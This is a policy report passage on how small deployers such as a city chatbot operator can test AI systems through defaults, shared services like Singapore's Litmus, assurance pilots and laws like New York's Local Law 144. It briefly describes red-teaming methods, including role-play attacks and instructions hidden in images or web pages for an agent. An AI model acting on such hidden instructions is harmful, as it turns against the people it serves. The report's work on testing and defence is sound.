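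*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided the problem by using the full records of two organisations that test nudges for US government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The government trials mostly tested letters, emails and reminders rather than defaults, so the 1.4-point average is a better guide to what Eastmere could expect from a monthly email saying "please rerun the test".

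Many of the defaults in these studies achieve their goal without further action, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension and they start saving. Testing a chatbot by default only produces a report, and somebody still has to fix any faults it finds. A default could therefore greatly increase how many deployers run a test but do little for how many act on the results. It would have more effect if a failed test also stopped the change from going live.

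### Leaked passwords and outdated software

Developers sometimes upload code that contains a secret, such as a password or an access key, which strangers can then use. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, has a default setting called push protection that scans code during upload and blocks the upload if it finds a secret it recognises. The developer can remove the secret or override the block.

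GitHub introduced push protection in stages. In April 2022 it offered a trial version to customers of its paid security product. By May 2023 the feature had prevented 17,000 potential leaks, according to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public repositories* (2023). From August 2023 any user could switch it on. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced that the feature would be on by default for all uploads to public repositories, which are folders of code that anyone can read. In April 2025 GitHub reported that the default had blocked millions of secrets in about a year.

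The increase from 17,000 to millions is at least a hundredfold, but not all of it came from changing the default. The early users were paying customers, while the later figure covers everyone who uploads public code. GitHub hasn't published the share of similar users who had the protection before and after the change, which would show how much of the increase came from the default.

Leaks also remained common. GitHub counted more than 39 million leaked secrets in 2024. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), which used a different count, reports 23.8 million new ones in public code that year, up 25% from the year before. GitGuardian sells a rival product, so it has a reason to stress what GitHub misses. These figures don't prove that the default failed, because leaks might have risen faster without it. More than half of the secrets GitGuardian found were "generic", with no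 standard format for a scanner to recognise, so running a scanner by default may not catch them.

Warning people after a secret leaks seems to achieve less than blocking the leak. GitGuardian sent 1.9 million free warning emails in 2024, and found that 70% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still worked because their owners, warned or not, had not cancelled them.

GitHub's default also depends on the check being accurate. GitHub cites a 2023 comparison in which 75% of its scanner's findings were real secrets, compared with 46% for the next best tool. If more than half of the blocks were mistakes, many developers would probably learn to override them without looking.

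Automatically proposed updates are a weaker kind of automation, because a person still has to approve each change. Most programs rely on packages written by other people, and old versions often contain security holes. Some tools check for new versions and propose each update to the developer. Mirhosseini and Parnin studied 7,470 GitHub projects in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (2017). Projects with automatic proposals updated 1.6 times as often as those without, but developers accepted only about a third of the proposals. The projects with proposals had chosen to use the tool, so their developers may already have been more careful.

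### What an AI platform could run by default

Some AI companies already check customers' models without being asked. In 2025, for example, OpenAI tested newly fine-tuned models for several kinds of harmful output before customers could use them. This check is compulsory rather than a default. It would help a charity that fine-tunes a model on its own letters, but not Eastmere, which hasn't fine-tuned anything. Some government platforms have built-in guardrails, but these filter answers without measuring whether they are right. The free evaluation suites don't run until someone installs and connects them.

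The closest equivalent to GitHub's block would be a chatbot hosting service that tests each chatbot after every edit. It would ask the chatbot the deployer's saved questions and hold back the edit if the chatbot failed any question it must never fail, unless the deployer gave a reason to override the block. None of the studies of defaults or code checkers tested such a service, so any estimate of its effect is a guess by analogy.

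The test would have to be short. If Eastmere's chatbot takes five seconds to answer, 30 questions take two and a half minutes. Asking 100 questions three times each would take 25 minutes, which is longer than Facebook allowed for Infer. The service could run the 30 questions at each edit and the longer test overnight.

The warning would also have to reach the right person. At Eastmere the IT officer edits the instructions, but the housing office edits the web pages. If the student page goes wrong, the warning should appear when a housing officer saves it, because that officer knows the rule and has it in mind. A message to the IT officer the next morning would have the same problem as Infer's nightly reports.

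### Alert fatigue and badly chosen defaults

Alert fatigue happens when people stop paying attention to warnings because too many of them need no action. Suppose Eastmere's judge checked 500 answers every night and flagged 40 of them. At a minute per flag, the officer would spend more than 13 hours a month reading flags, most of them false. The officer would probably stop reading them within weeks and then miss the real failures.

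Infer reduces the burden by reporting only faults that a change has introduced. This works less well for a chatbot, because its answers and the judge's verdicts can both vary between runs. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of right answers at random, testing 100 right answers would produce about five false flags each time. Nearly all would be on different questions from the previous run, so they would look like new faults even if nobody had changed the chatbot.

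The service could ask each flagged question again and warn the officer only if the judge flags the second answer too. That would cut false alarms from five per run to about one every four runs. But it would hide faults that come and go, like those in New York's chatbot. If a question gets a bad answer on one attempt in ten, the service would warn the officer in only 1% of runs instead of 10%, even with a perfect judge. The service should therefore skip the second attempt for the few questions where a single failure is serious, such as those about suicide.

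A backlog of old faults causes fatigue too. Developers at Google ignored compiler warnings, so engineers there turned the most reliable checks into errors that stop a program from being built. Before switching on each check, they fixed every existing case themselves so that old faults wouldn't block anyone's work. Sadowski and colleagues report that 57% of the developers who received one of these fixes were happy about it and only 2% objected. Eastmere should likewise fix its 16 known failures before a test can block edits, or the first edits will fail because of faults they didn't introduce.

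People will bypass some blocks, and the number of bypasses is useful information. GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* describes a page where an organisation can see how many secrets push protection blocked and how many times staff bypassed it. Frequent bypasses could mean that staff are careless or that the check is wrong, so someone has to look at a few cases to find out.

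A default can also suit its designers better than its users. Retrograde uses categories from US civil rights law to identify data columns that are probably sensitive, so users in other countries may need to correct the list. GitHub's *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default* (2024) describes a default setting that covered only new public repositories owned by personal accounts, not those owned by organisations such as charities. For a housing chatbot, the worst default might be a judge that, like Aymara's, counts every refusal as safe.

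Users therefore need a way to change defaults, but Google learned not to let each person choose separately. In Tricorder, teams turn optional checks on or off for a whole project, so everyone working on it sees the same warnings. By January 2018, about 2,500 projects had turned on at least one of about 70 optional checks. Eastmere could follow the same rule. If the officer turned off a noisy check, it would go off for the housing office too, and the settings would record who turned it off, why, and when to try it again.

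## Shared services that run the tests for deployers

Even if a hosting company ran Eastmere's test after every edit, somebody would still have to write the questions, check the judge and keep both up to date. A central body can do much of this work once for many deployers. It keeps the tests, runs them on each application and sends back a report. Singapore's government has built such a service for its own agencies. American hospitals, some charities and small water utilities can get related help.

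### Litmus, from connection to report

Singapore's GovTech runs Litmus. Goh, Khoo and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at GovTech, describe the method behind it in *Measuring What Matters* (2025).

An agency's developers first provide a single endpoint through which a program can send prompts to the whole application. The testers see only the inputs and outputs, as a member of the public would. Litmus can also test a model on its own, according to the United Nations Development Programme's article *Responsible AI* (2025), so a team still has to make sure it connects the whole application.

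The team then picks from four categories of test, which GovTech Singapore's *How It Works* (2025) lists as security, undesirable content, specialised advice and politics. The security test checks whether a user can get past the rules by asking the chatbot to play a role. The political tests check that a government chatbot stays neutral on elections and national policy.

GovTech wrote its prompts for Singapore. One is "Can I take Panadol and antihistamine together?" and others are in Singlish, the local mix of English, Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects. Agencies can skip tests that conflict with an application's purpose. A chatbot that teaches biology, for example, has to discuss medical subjects, so it isn't given the medical advice test.

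The basic set has 1,600 prompts. A judge marks each reply safe or unsafe, often by checking whether the chatbot refused, and the score is the share of safe replies. The default pass mark of 95% allows 80 unsafe replies. IMDA defends this tolerance by arguing that most users are harmless and no application can resist every clever attack. But even one reply that contains harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens requires investigation and a remedy, whatever the overall score.

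Teams can start a test from a web page or run it automatically through continuous integration, according to GovTech's overview page for Litmus. The table divides the six things a test needs between GovTech and the agency.

| What a test needs | GovTech | The agency |
|---|---|---|
| A risk to test | Offers four categories | Picks those that apply |
| A connection | Runs the service | Provides the address |
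| Test inputs | Writes and updates the prompts | Adds anything specific to its work |
| A scoring method | Supplies the judge | Reads the failures |
| A pass mark | Sets the default of 95% | Keeps or changes it |
| Someone to act | Gives advice and support | Repairs the application |

A similar service would save Eastmere's officer from writing attacks and insults, but it might mark correct answers as failures. Eastmere's chatbot exists to explain housing rules, and a test could treat those explanations as unsafe legal advice. Goh and colleagues warn that a safety score doesn't measure whether an application is useful.

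### The pilot on two chatbots

Before developing Litmus, GovTech tried the method on two public chatbots that were about to launch. It used the 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, which it made by applying attack templates to create 21 versions of each basic prompt. The harder prompts can show how well a chatbot handles attacks as they become more sophisticated, but they cover no more subjects than the basic ones.

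The two chatbots responded quite differently because their teams had configured them for different jobs. An LLM judge was the best way to recognise refusals from both. This matters for a shared service, which can't easily maintain a separate list of refusal phrases for every agency.

Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the teams to deal with them before release, and that the people responsible for the chatbots became more confident in them. The paper doesn't include the scores, the number of faults or the hours of work, so nobody outside GovTech can judge how much the pilot achieved. The increased confidence is weak evidence, since a good score on a poor test would also raise it.

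GovTech's overview page still labelled Litmus a "proof of concept" in May 2025. That August, UNDP reported that agencies were piloting it for a range of uses. By November, GovTech Singapore's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) advised agencies to test with Litmus before launch. GovTech does not appear to have published how many agencies or applications have used Litmus, how many tested again after a change, or how many fixed something. It does release usage figures for other products. More than half of Singapore's 150,000 public officers regularly use Pair, the government's own chatbot, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026).

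### Sentinel and PlatformAI

Sentinel, also from GovTech, provides guardrails that check for problems such as abuse, personal data, prompt injection and invented facts, and can flag, block or change what they find. Agencies can adjust the confidence threshold at which a filter acts. GovTech describes Sentinel as a closed trial for public officers and government applications, and there seem to be no published figures on its use either.

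LionGuard 2, one of GovTech's filters, shows why a government might build its own. In GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, a GovTech data scientist explains that Western companies' filters work less well in Singapore, where people use Singlish and switch languages mid-conversation. A single agency would have trouble justifying the cost of a new filter, but GovTech can spread that cost across all agencies.

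Agencies that use PlatformAI, GovTech's shared platform for building AI applications, get approved commercial models with Sentinel's guardrails built in, according to Thian in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. The guardrails are in effect a default, and experience in other fields suggests this will make them far more common. Thian describes no similar automatic link to Litmus, so teams apparently still have to decide to test.

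Filters also make mistakes that only a test can measure. Suppose a resident tells Eastmere's chatbot, "My husband hits me and I need somewhere to live." A filter set to block violent content might stop the message, and the resident would get no help. Raising the threshold would let it through, along with some messages the city does want to block.

Singapore can do all this because GovTech has 3,900 employees who support more than 50 agencies. It posts about 1,600 engineers to agencies for technical support. Eastmere couldn't build anything similar, but a national government or an association of cities might.

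### Hospitals and clinics

Epic, the largest supplier of patient-record software to American hospitals, released a free, open-source suite for evaluating models, called seismometer, in 2024. A hospital loads a model's past predictions, what happened to each patient, and details such as age and sex. The software produces a standard set of charts on the model's accuracy, its performance for different groups, and patients' outcomes after staff intervened. The hospital can repeat the analysis later to see whether the model has become less accurate.

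With seismometer, unlike Litmus, the hospital runs the test itself, so patients' data can stay on the hospital's computers. The test inputs are also easier to get. A hospital testing a model that predicts falls already has records of who fell, while Eastmere has no record of which answers were right. But seismometer was designed mainly for predictions of this kind, and is much less useful for testing software that drafts consultation notes.

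Hospitals that use another supplier's records system can download seismometer too, but they have to put their data in the format it needs. A rural clinic may have nobody who can do that. The Health AI Partnership, a US group with roots at Duke University's health system, offers hands-on support to community health centres and other providers with few resources through its Practice Network. Mentors, unlike software, can help a clinic decide whether to buy a tool at all, but each can support only a few clinics.

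Clinics that share a record system could also share the testing. OCHIN, an American non-profit, provides Epic's software to a network of community clinics, and an organization like it could test a model once for all its members. It would need to report each clinic's results separately, because the overall figure could hide poor results at one clinic. Suppose a model is right for 90% of 10,000 patients across 50 clinics. If its accuracy dropped to 60% for the 200 patients at one clinic, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

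### Testing firms paired with deployers

Some deployers need a person to design a test with them. In 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. One participant was Changi Airport, whose chatbot AskMax answers passengers' questions about check-in, transit and shops. The pilot paired the airport with PRISM Eval, a Paris firm whose software tried to provoke unsafe replies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025).

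Most of the known participants were companies or large institutions, but CheckMate was much closer to an under-resourced deployer. Volunteers run this WhatsApp service, which helps people identify scams and false claims. Its AI agent can read screenshots, check links and browse web pages, so a scammer could hide instructions for it in an image or a web page.

Advai, a British testing firm, began with public sets of attacks, including one of 300 samples and another of 100, which gave a quick first impression. Its testers then wrote 386 prompts for CheckMate, using role play, doctored content and slight changes to typical scam messages. IMDA reports that tests written for the service were essential for finding weaknesses specific to it. Volunteers could have run the public tests, but would have struggled to write the 386 prompts. IMDA's case study doesn't say how many attacks succeeded or what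 CheckMate changed afterwards.

In another pairing, Fourtitude, which builds customer service chatbots for companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, worked with the testing firm AIDX to test whether its chatbots handled race, religion and culture with care. Fourtitude wrote 68 questions from its knowledge of those countries. AIDX used AI to turn them into 680 hostile prompts and combined these with ten attack techniques. The same division of work would suit Eastmere, whose housing office could supply its hardest questions about benefits and leave the technical work to a specialist.

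AI Verify Foundation found that testers in the pilot mostly used data specific to the application. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for offensive content in public applications. Deployers therefore still needed questions written for their own application, and expert help gave them someone who knew how to write those questions and what to do with the answers.

In October 2026 the foundation accredited its first five testing firms, including AIDX. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that the foundation examines firms' technical skill, track record and finances. Accreditation lasts a year and covers particular kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The list will help a charity that can't judge a tester's competence if it can afford to hire one, but neither article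 mentions a subsidy.

An outside test also goes out of date. The Star quotes GovTech's chief executive as saying that hiring a firm to look for security holes can take a couple of months, and that a system tested once a year is secure only once a year. A chatbot whose documents change every month has the same problem, so hired testers should leave the deployer a set of questions to run again.

### Help for charities

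The Agency Fund, which finances non-profit organisations, mostly in poorer countries, gives selected charities money and technical help to build and evaluate AI products. With partners that include the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, it has promoted four levels of evaluation. A food charity with a chatbot could apply them like this:

1. The model's answers. Does the chatbot give the right opening hours and rules?
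2. The product. Do people finish their conversations and come back?
3. The users. Do they understand what help they can get, and do they ask for it?
4. The result. Do fewer families go hungry than would have without the chatbot?

Most free evaluation suites cover only the first level. A charity can handle the second by counting finished conversations in its logs, but the third takes interviews or surveys, and the fourth usually needs a comparison group and a researcher. A funder's help is most valuable at the fourth level, because few charities employ anyone who can design a trial. That help is expensive, so it goes to a few chosen organisations. Others can use the four questions for free, but will probably stop after the second.

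### A precedent from cybersecurity

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has offered free scans of internet-connected systems for years. It has promoted them particularly to water utilities, many of which are as short of staff as Eastmere. To enrol, a utility emails CISA, signs a form and lists its public internet addresses. CISA then scans those addresses from outside for known weaknesses, such as outdated software, and sends the utility a weekly report. The utility doesn't have to install anything or write any questions.

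Even so, most utilities have probably not enrolled. In a report on its security goals, CISA counted 7,791 organisations from all kinds of critical infrastructure in the service by August 2024. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so even if every enrolled organisation were one of them, fewer than one in six would be taking part. A free service that needs almost no set-up can still fail to reach most of the organisations it would suit, perhaps because they haven't heard of it or don't want a government agency examining their systems.

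CISA says that organisations typically reduce their risk and exposure by 40% in their first year of scanning. This is encouraging because the figure measures how much organisations fixed, not how much the scans reported. But there is no comparison group, and utilities that volunteer for scanning may be the most willing to fix the problems it finds.

Security scans are also easier to centralise than chatbot tests. An outdated program has the same vulnerability in every town, and installing an update usually fixes it. But whether a chatbot's answer about housing benefit is wrong depends on local rules, and if it is, somebody has to trace the cause.

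### Objections to central testing

Suppliers have an interest in good results. Epic reported that its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found a score of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

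Seismometer partly answers this objection because the hospital uses its own data and anyone can inspect the code, but Epic still chose which charts to include. GovTech has a similar conflict of interest when it tests chatbots that its own engineers helped build. An accredited firm could retest a sample, but a firm that depends on repeat business also has a reason to please the client. Publishing the failures as well as the scores would help outsiders notice a lenient test.

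A more serious problem for Eastmere is that shared tests miss local faults. New York's chatbot could have refused every insult and attack in a general test and still told landlords to turn away tenants with vouchers. A general list of hostile prompts would also miss mistakes with specialist vocabulary. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) describes a model that was analysing a medical report and took "collateral" in "collateral ligament", a part of the knee, for a financial term, which ruined the rest of the analysis.

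The central service should run each deployer's own questions alongside the shared ones. Some questions that seem local can also be shared. For example, ten cities that administer the same national benefit could write the questions on national rules together, and each could add its own on office hours, forms and local exceptions.

The savings depend on which questions deployers can share. At ten minutes per question and $50 an hour, as assumed earlier, writing 1,600 general prompts would cost about $13,300. Divided among 50 agencies, that is about $267 each, plus about $31 in model calls for each run. Eastmere would still spend about $830 to write 100 questions of its own. If it shared the cost of 60 of them equally with nine other cities, it would spend about $380.

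Shared services need funding beyond the first year, and free ones can lose it. MS-ISAC, a centre that helps American state and local governments deal with cyberattacks, began charging for membership after its federal money ended in September 2025. A central contract is one alternative. Singapore's agencies can hire private security testers through a joint tender, and according to Thian, GovTech has added tiers so that the most critical services get more expert testers rather than the lowest bidder. Model makers could also contribute. Goh and colleagues worry that testing applications may shift the burden away from model makers, and stress that it should add to the makers' own tests rather than replace them.

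A deployer that outsources testing also loses some skill. If a testing service sends Eastmere's officer a score of 96% every month, the officer may never learn what the chatbot gets wrong, and won't notice when the test stops matching Eastmere's service. But an officer who has no time to test isn't gaining any skill either. Before issuing a pass, a testing service could ask each deployer to contribute a few questions and read a few failed conversations. GovTech says it wants agencies to build deeper skills of their own, but it has not published evidence on whether using Litmus helps them do so.

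Finally, a team with good guardrails still needs to test, though it may feel that it doesn't. Guardrails stop some harm that a test would only record, and a small team with a day to spare might reasonably install them first. But an abuse filter won't stop a polite answer that gives the wrong income limit.

In the Assurance Pilot, the testing firm Vulcan also found that guardrails on a manufacturer's internal chatbot that worked in English could fail in Chinese, which the company's English-speaking staff would have had no reason to suspect. Eastmere could run the same questions in each language its residents use, once with the filters on and once with them off. If the chatbot passes only with the filters on, the city depends on them, and the officer should test again whenever the supplier changes them.

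## Legal duties and purchasing rules

Shared services reach only the deployers that sign up, and even free security scans have probably not reached most American water utilities. A law could require deployers to test, or a buyer could refuse to accept a product until its seller has tested it. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Its law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot like Eastmere's, but it shows how organisations respond when testing is mandatory.

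### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

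The main calculation is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

The city's rules include a worked example, from which these four rows come.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
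| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The ratio for Native American women is just below 0.8 here, but it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of the 17. The auditor could also leave out their ratio because they make up less than 2% of the data, but the summary would still have to include their numbers and a justification for the omission.

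Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The audit only has to cover sex, race and ethnicity, so it can leave out age and disability. It also doesn't check whether the people the tool prefers do the job well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

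The law's text has no exemption for small employers, but the rules let employers share an audit. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on other employers' results, and one that has used it can rely on them if it contributes its own data. Sharing lowers the audit's cost and gives it more data, but it can also hide a tool's poor performance at one employer. Clinics that share a test face the same risk.

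### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if a clinic ranks applicants by a software score worth 40%, an interview worth 30% and a CV worth 30%. If the clinic weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the others, the law no longer applies, even though the software and its biases are the same and nobody outside the clinic can see the change in how it uses the score.

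For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

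An employer with no audit online may use no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be breaking the law, so that 5% is not a compliance rate. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public can't tell which. When they emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or care homes. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

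One company replied that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. A duty to test can therefore reduce the use of AI without producing any tests. Whether this helps applicants depends on how fair the human hiring process is, and no law requires a bias audit of that process.

Some employers apparently tested their tools and kept the results to themselves. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. A low ratio on a public website could become evidence in a discrimination case, which may cost far more than the city's fines. The law may therefore have led to more testing than the 18 reports suggest, while giving employers a reason to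 publish only favorable results.

This also makes it hard to compare the law with voluntary testing. Hospitals only had to tick a box to report that they had checked their models for bias, while the New York study counted documents.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this work and had not had many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

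Complaints under New York City's AI hiring law were getting lost. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years. The reviewers made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even perfect routing would not have produced many complaints, because applicants seldom know that software has ranked them.

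The agency had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the methods. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the reviews could reveal careless audits but not employers that had skipped the audit.

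Wright and colleagues had thought that the agency had no power to investigate before someone complained. The Comptroller concluded that the agency could do so but rarely did. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city promised to check that employers renew their audits each year and to consult the technology office's experts. But it declined to set up a way of finding violators without relying on complaints, or to study why complaints were so rare. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though they work for a firm that sells help with these audits.

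The agency has changed since then. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over in January 2026. His first priorities were hidden fees, hard-to-cancel subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) doesn't mention Local Law 144 among them. By October Levine had set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

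Additional staff can check the audits that employers post. But to find missing audits, the agency would have to ask employers how much weight they give the software, an approach it rejected a year earlier.

### Federal agencies that test their own AI

US federal agencies have a broader duty under memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025. The duty covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone gets a benefit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real use and assess its likely effects in writing. Once the system is in use, the agency must keep monitoring it.

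The memorandum sensibly allows an agency that can't inspect a rented model or its training data to send the model questions and examine the answers, or to give the vendor test data and ask for the results. Eastmere's officer could use either method.

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to make existing systems comply or stop using them. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement by explaining in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency reports the waiver to the budget office and publishes a summary. The public summary improves on New York's law, which lets an employer decide in private that it isn't covered, but the official who grants the waiver still works for the agency that wants to use the system.

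An earlier version of the duty had a deadline of 1 December 2024. That month, agencies published an inventory of more than 1,700 AI uses, 227 of which could affect rights or safety. The budget office gave agencies up to another year for most of those 227, so the first deadline did more to identify systems that needed tests than to get them tested.

Inventories are also weak evidence that a test was good, because agencies fill in the entries themselves and don't have to attach the test questions or the failures. New York City's list of algorithmic tools has the same weakness. A state review in August 2026 criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI (City & State, 2026). The technology office replied that the latest list contained a record number of tools. Although that shows better reporting, it doesn't show that the tools were tested any better.

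### What the EU asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act makes the provider responsible for most of the testing. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits, the provider must test the system before release and document its accuracy. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also complete a written assessment of the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, but they can do this without testing the system.

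A small public body can become a provider without realizing it. If a European city the size of Eastmere paid a contractor to build software that decides who qualifies for housing benefit, then launched it under the city's name, the city would probably count as the provider. It would then be responsible for all the tests, even if the contractor had since left. A chatbot that only explains the benefit rules would probably not be high-risk. The city's main duty would be to make clear to residents that they are talking to a machine.

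These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and amendments in 2026 moved the start to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So there is no evidence yet on whether the duties increase testing. Small firms get lower maximum fines, simpler documentation and priority access to supervised trials, but they are not exempt from the main duties.

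### Asking the seller for results

Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for compliance, although most of them lease their tools. Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's model and training data. Buyers can address this before signing, while they still have bargaining power.

Nari Johnson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how they buy AI. They found that cities can acquire AI without the usual competitive tendering, for example as a small purchase, a free tool or a new feature in software they already have. A rule that applies only to formal tenders won't cover AI acquired in these ways.

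The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies started by the city of San José, California, publishes free templates for buyers. One is a fact sheet on which the vendor describes the system's training data, performance and known limits, and another contains standard contract terms. With a common form, a city doesn't have to write its own questions and a vendor can reuse its answers. But because the vendor writes the answers, a contractor could truthfully report 97% accuracy for a chatbot it had tested on another city's documents, and Eastmere would learn little about the chatbot's accuracy on its own documents.

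Eastmere would have got more from a few specific terms in its original contract.

| Contract term | What Eastmere would have gained |
|---|---|
| The seller asks the chatbot the city's own questions before the final payment, and hands over every answer | Evidence about the whole application, including its failures |
| The city may test the service itself at an agreed speed | No wait for the host to lift its limit on requests |
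| The seller announces changes to the model and repeats the test | A second test, without anyone having to remember it |
| The city keeps the questions, the adapter and the settings | A test that still works after the contractor has left |

Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, recommend similar terms to employers, including help with audits and notice of changes. The first term still requires a housing officer to write the questions. Eastmere could probably get all four terms from a local contractor that needs the work, but it has no such bargaining power with the company that makes the foundation model. Several cities buying together would have more bargaining power.

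The UK considered requiring companies that sell AI to the government to complete AI Management Essentials, the self-assessment questionnaire that DSIT later withdrew. According to the *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025), an overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that this would give companies a strong incentive to adopt good practices. Most also thought it could harm competition, mainly by burdening small suppliers, which might stop bidding and leave the contracts to larger companies. Respondents suggested lighter requirements for small firms or small contracts, and more time to comply. They also wanted some form of audit, because companies would be assessing themselves.

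Both predictions are plausible but unconfirmed. The questionnaire covered management rather than products, so even if it had fully succeeded, it would have given the government no test results.

### Paperwork or testing

Legislators elsewhere have been moving towards requiring notices, which employers can write from the vendor's brochure. Connecticut's law on automated hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but drops the bias audit. Employers have to tell applicants which tool they use, what it is for and what data it analyses. Illinois also requires notices, though it has postponed the detailed rules.

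Connecticut gives employers one reason to test. Cunningham and Witt explain that courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination suits, so an employer that finds and fixes a problem could be better off in court. In New York, an employer that publishes a bad result gets no legal protection for doing so. A city that wanted more tests could adopt Connecticut's rule and let deployers report a fault privately, with some time to repair it before publication. The public would wait longer for the result, so this would be a poor arrangement for a fault that is already causing people to lose jobs or homes.

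Laws can also prohibit a harm and let the deployer decide how to prevent it. Illinois forbids AI that has a discriminatory effect on employees, whatever the employer intended. New York's proposed rule on customer service chatbots would bar companies from continuing to give customers incorrect information. Neither rule specifies a test, but a careful company would need one to know whether it was complying. A company that expects nobody to check can ignore both, so these rules depend even more on enforcement than a rule that requires a published audit.

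A specific testing duty can at least create demand for tools. Eticas, an auditing firm, built software called ITACA_144 to automate the tests New York requires. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the difficulties, including what data the tests need and how reliable it is. Software can quickly divide one selection rate by another, but it can't fill in an applicant's missing race or sex. The city's own worked example leaves out 250 people because that information is missing.

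### Whether to exempt small deployers

Much of the cost of a test doesn't depend on the deployer's size. A village with 400 residents and the same chatbot as Eastmere would pay nearly as much as the city for a first test, and an independent auditor would add a fee. Small deployers also have too little data for some tests. In the city's example, the group of 17 Native American women is so small that one decision could move the ratio from failing to passing. A clinic with 40 applicants a year would have this problem with every group. Because of these costs, a charity might switch off a chatbot that was doing more good than harm, or buy the cheapest certificate available.

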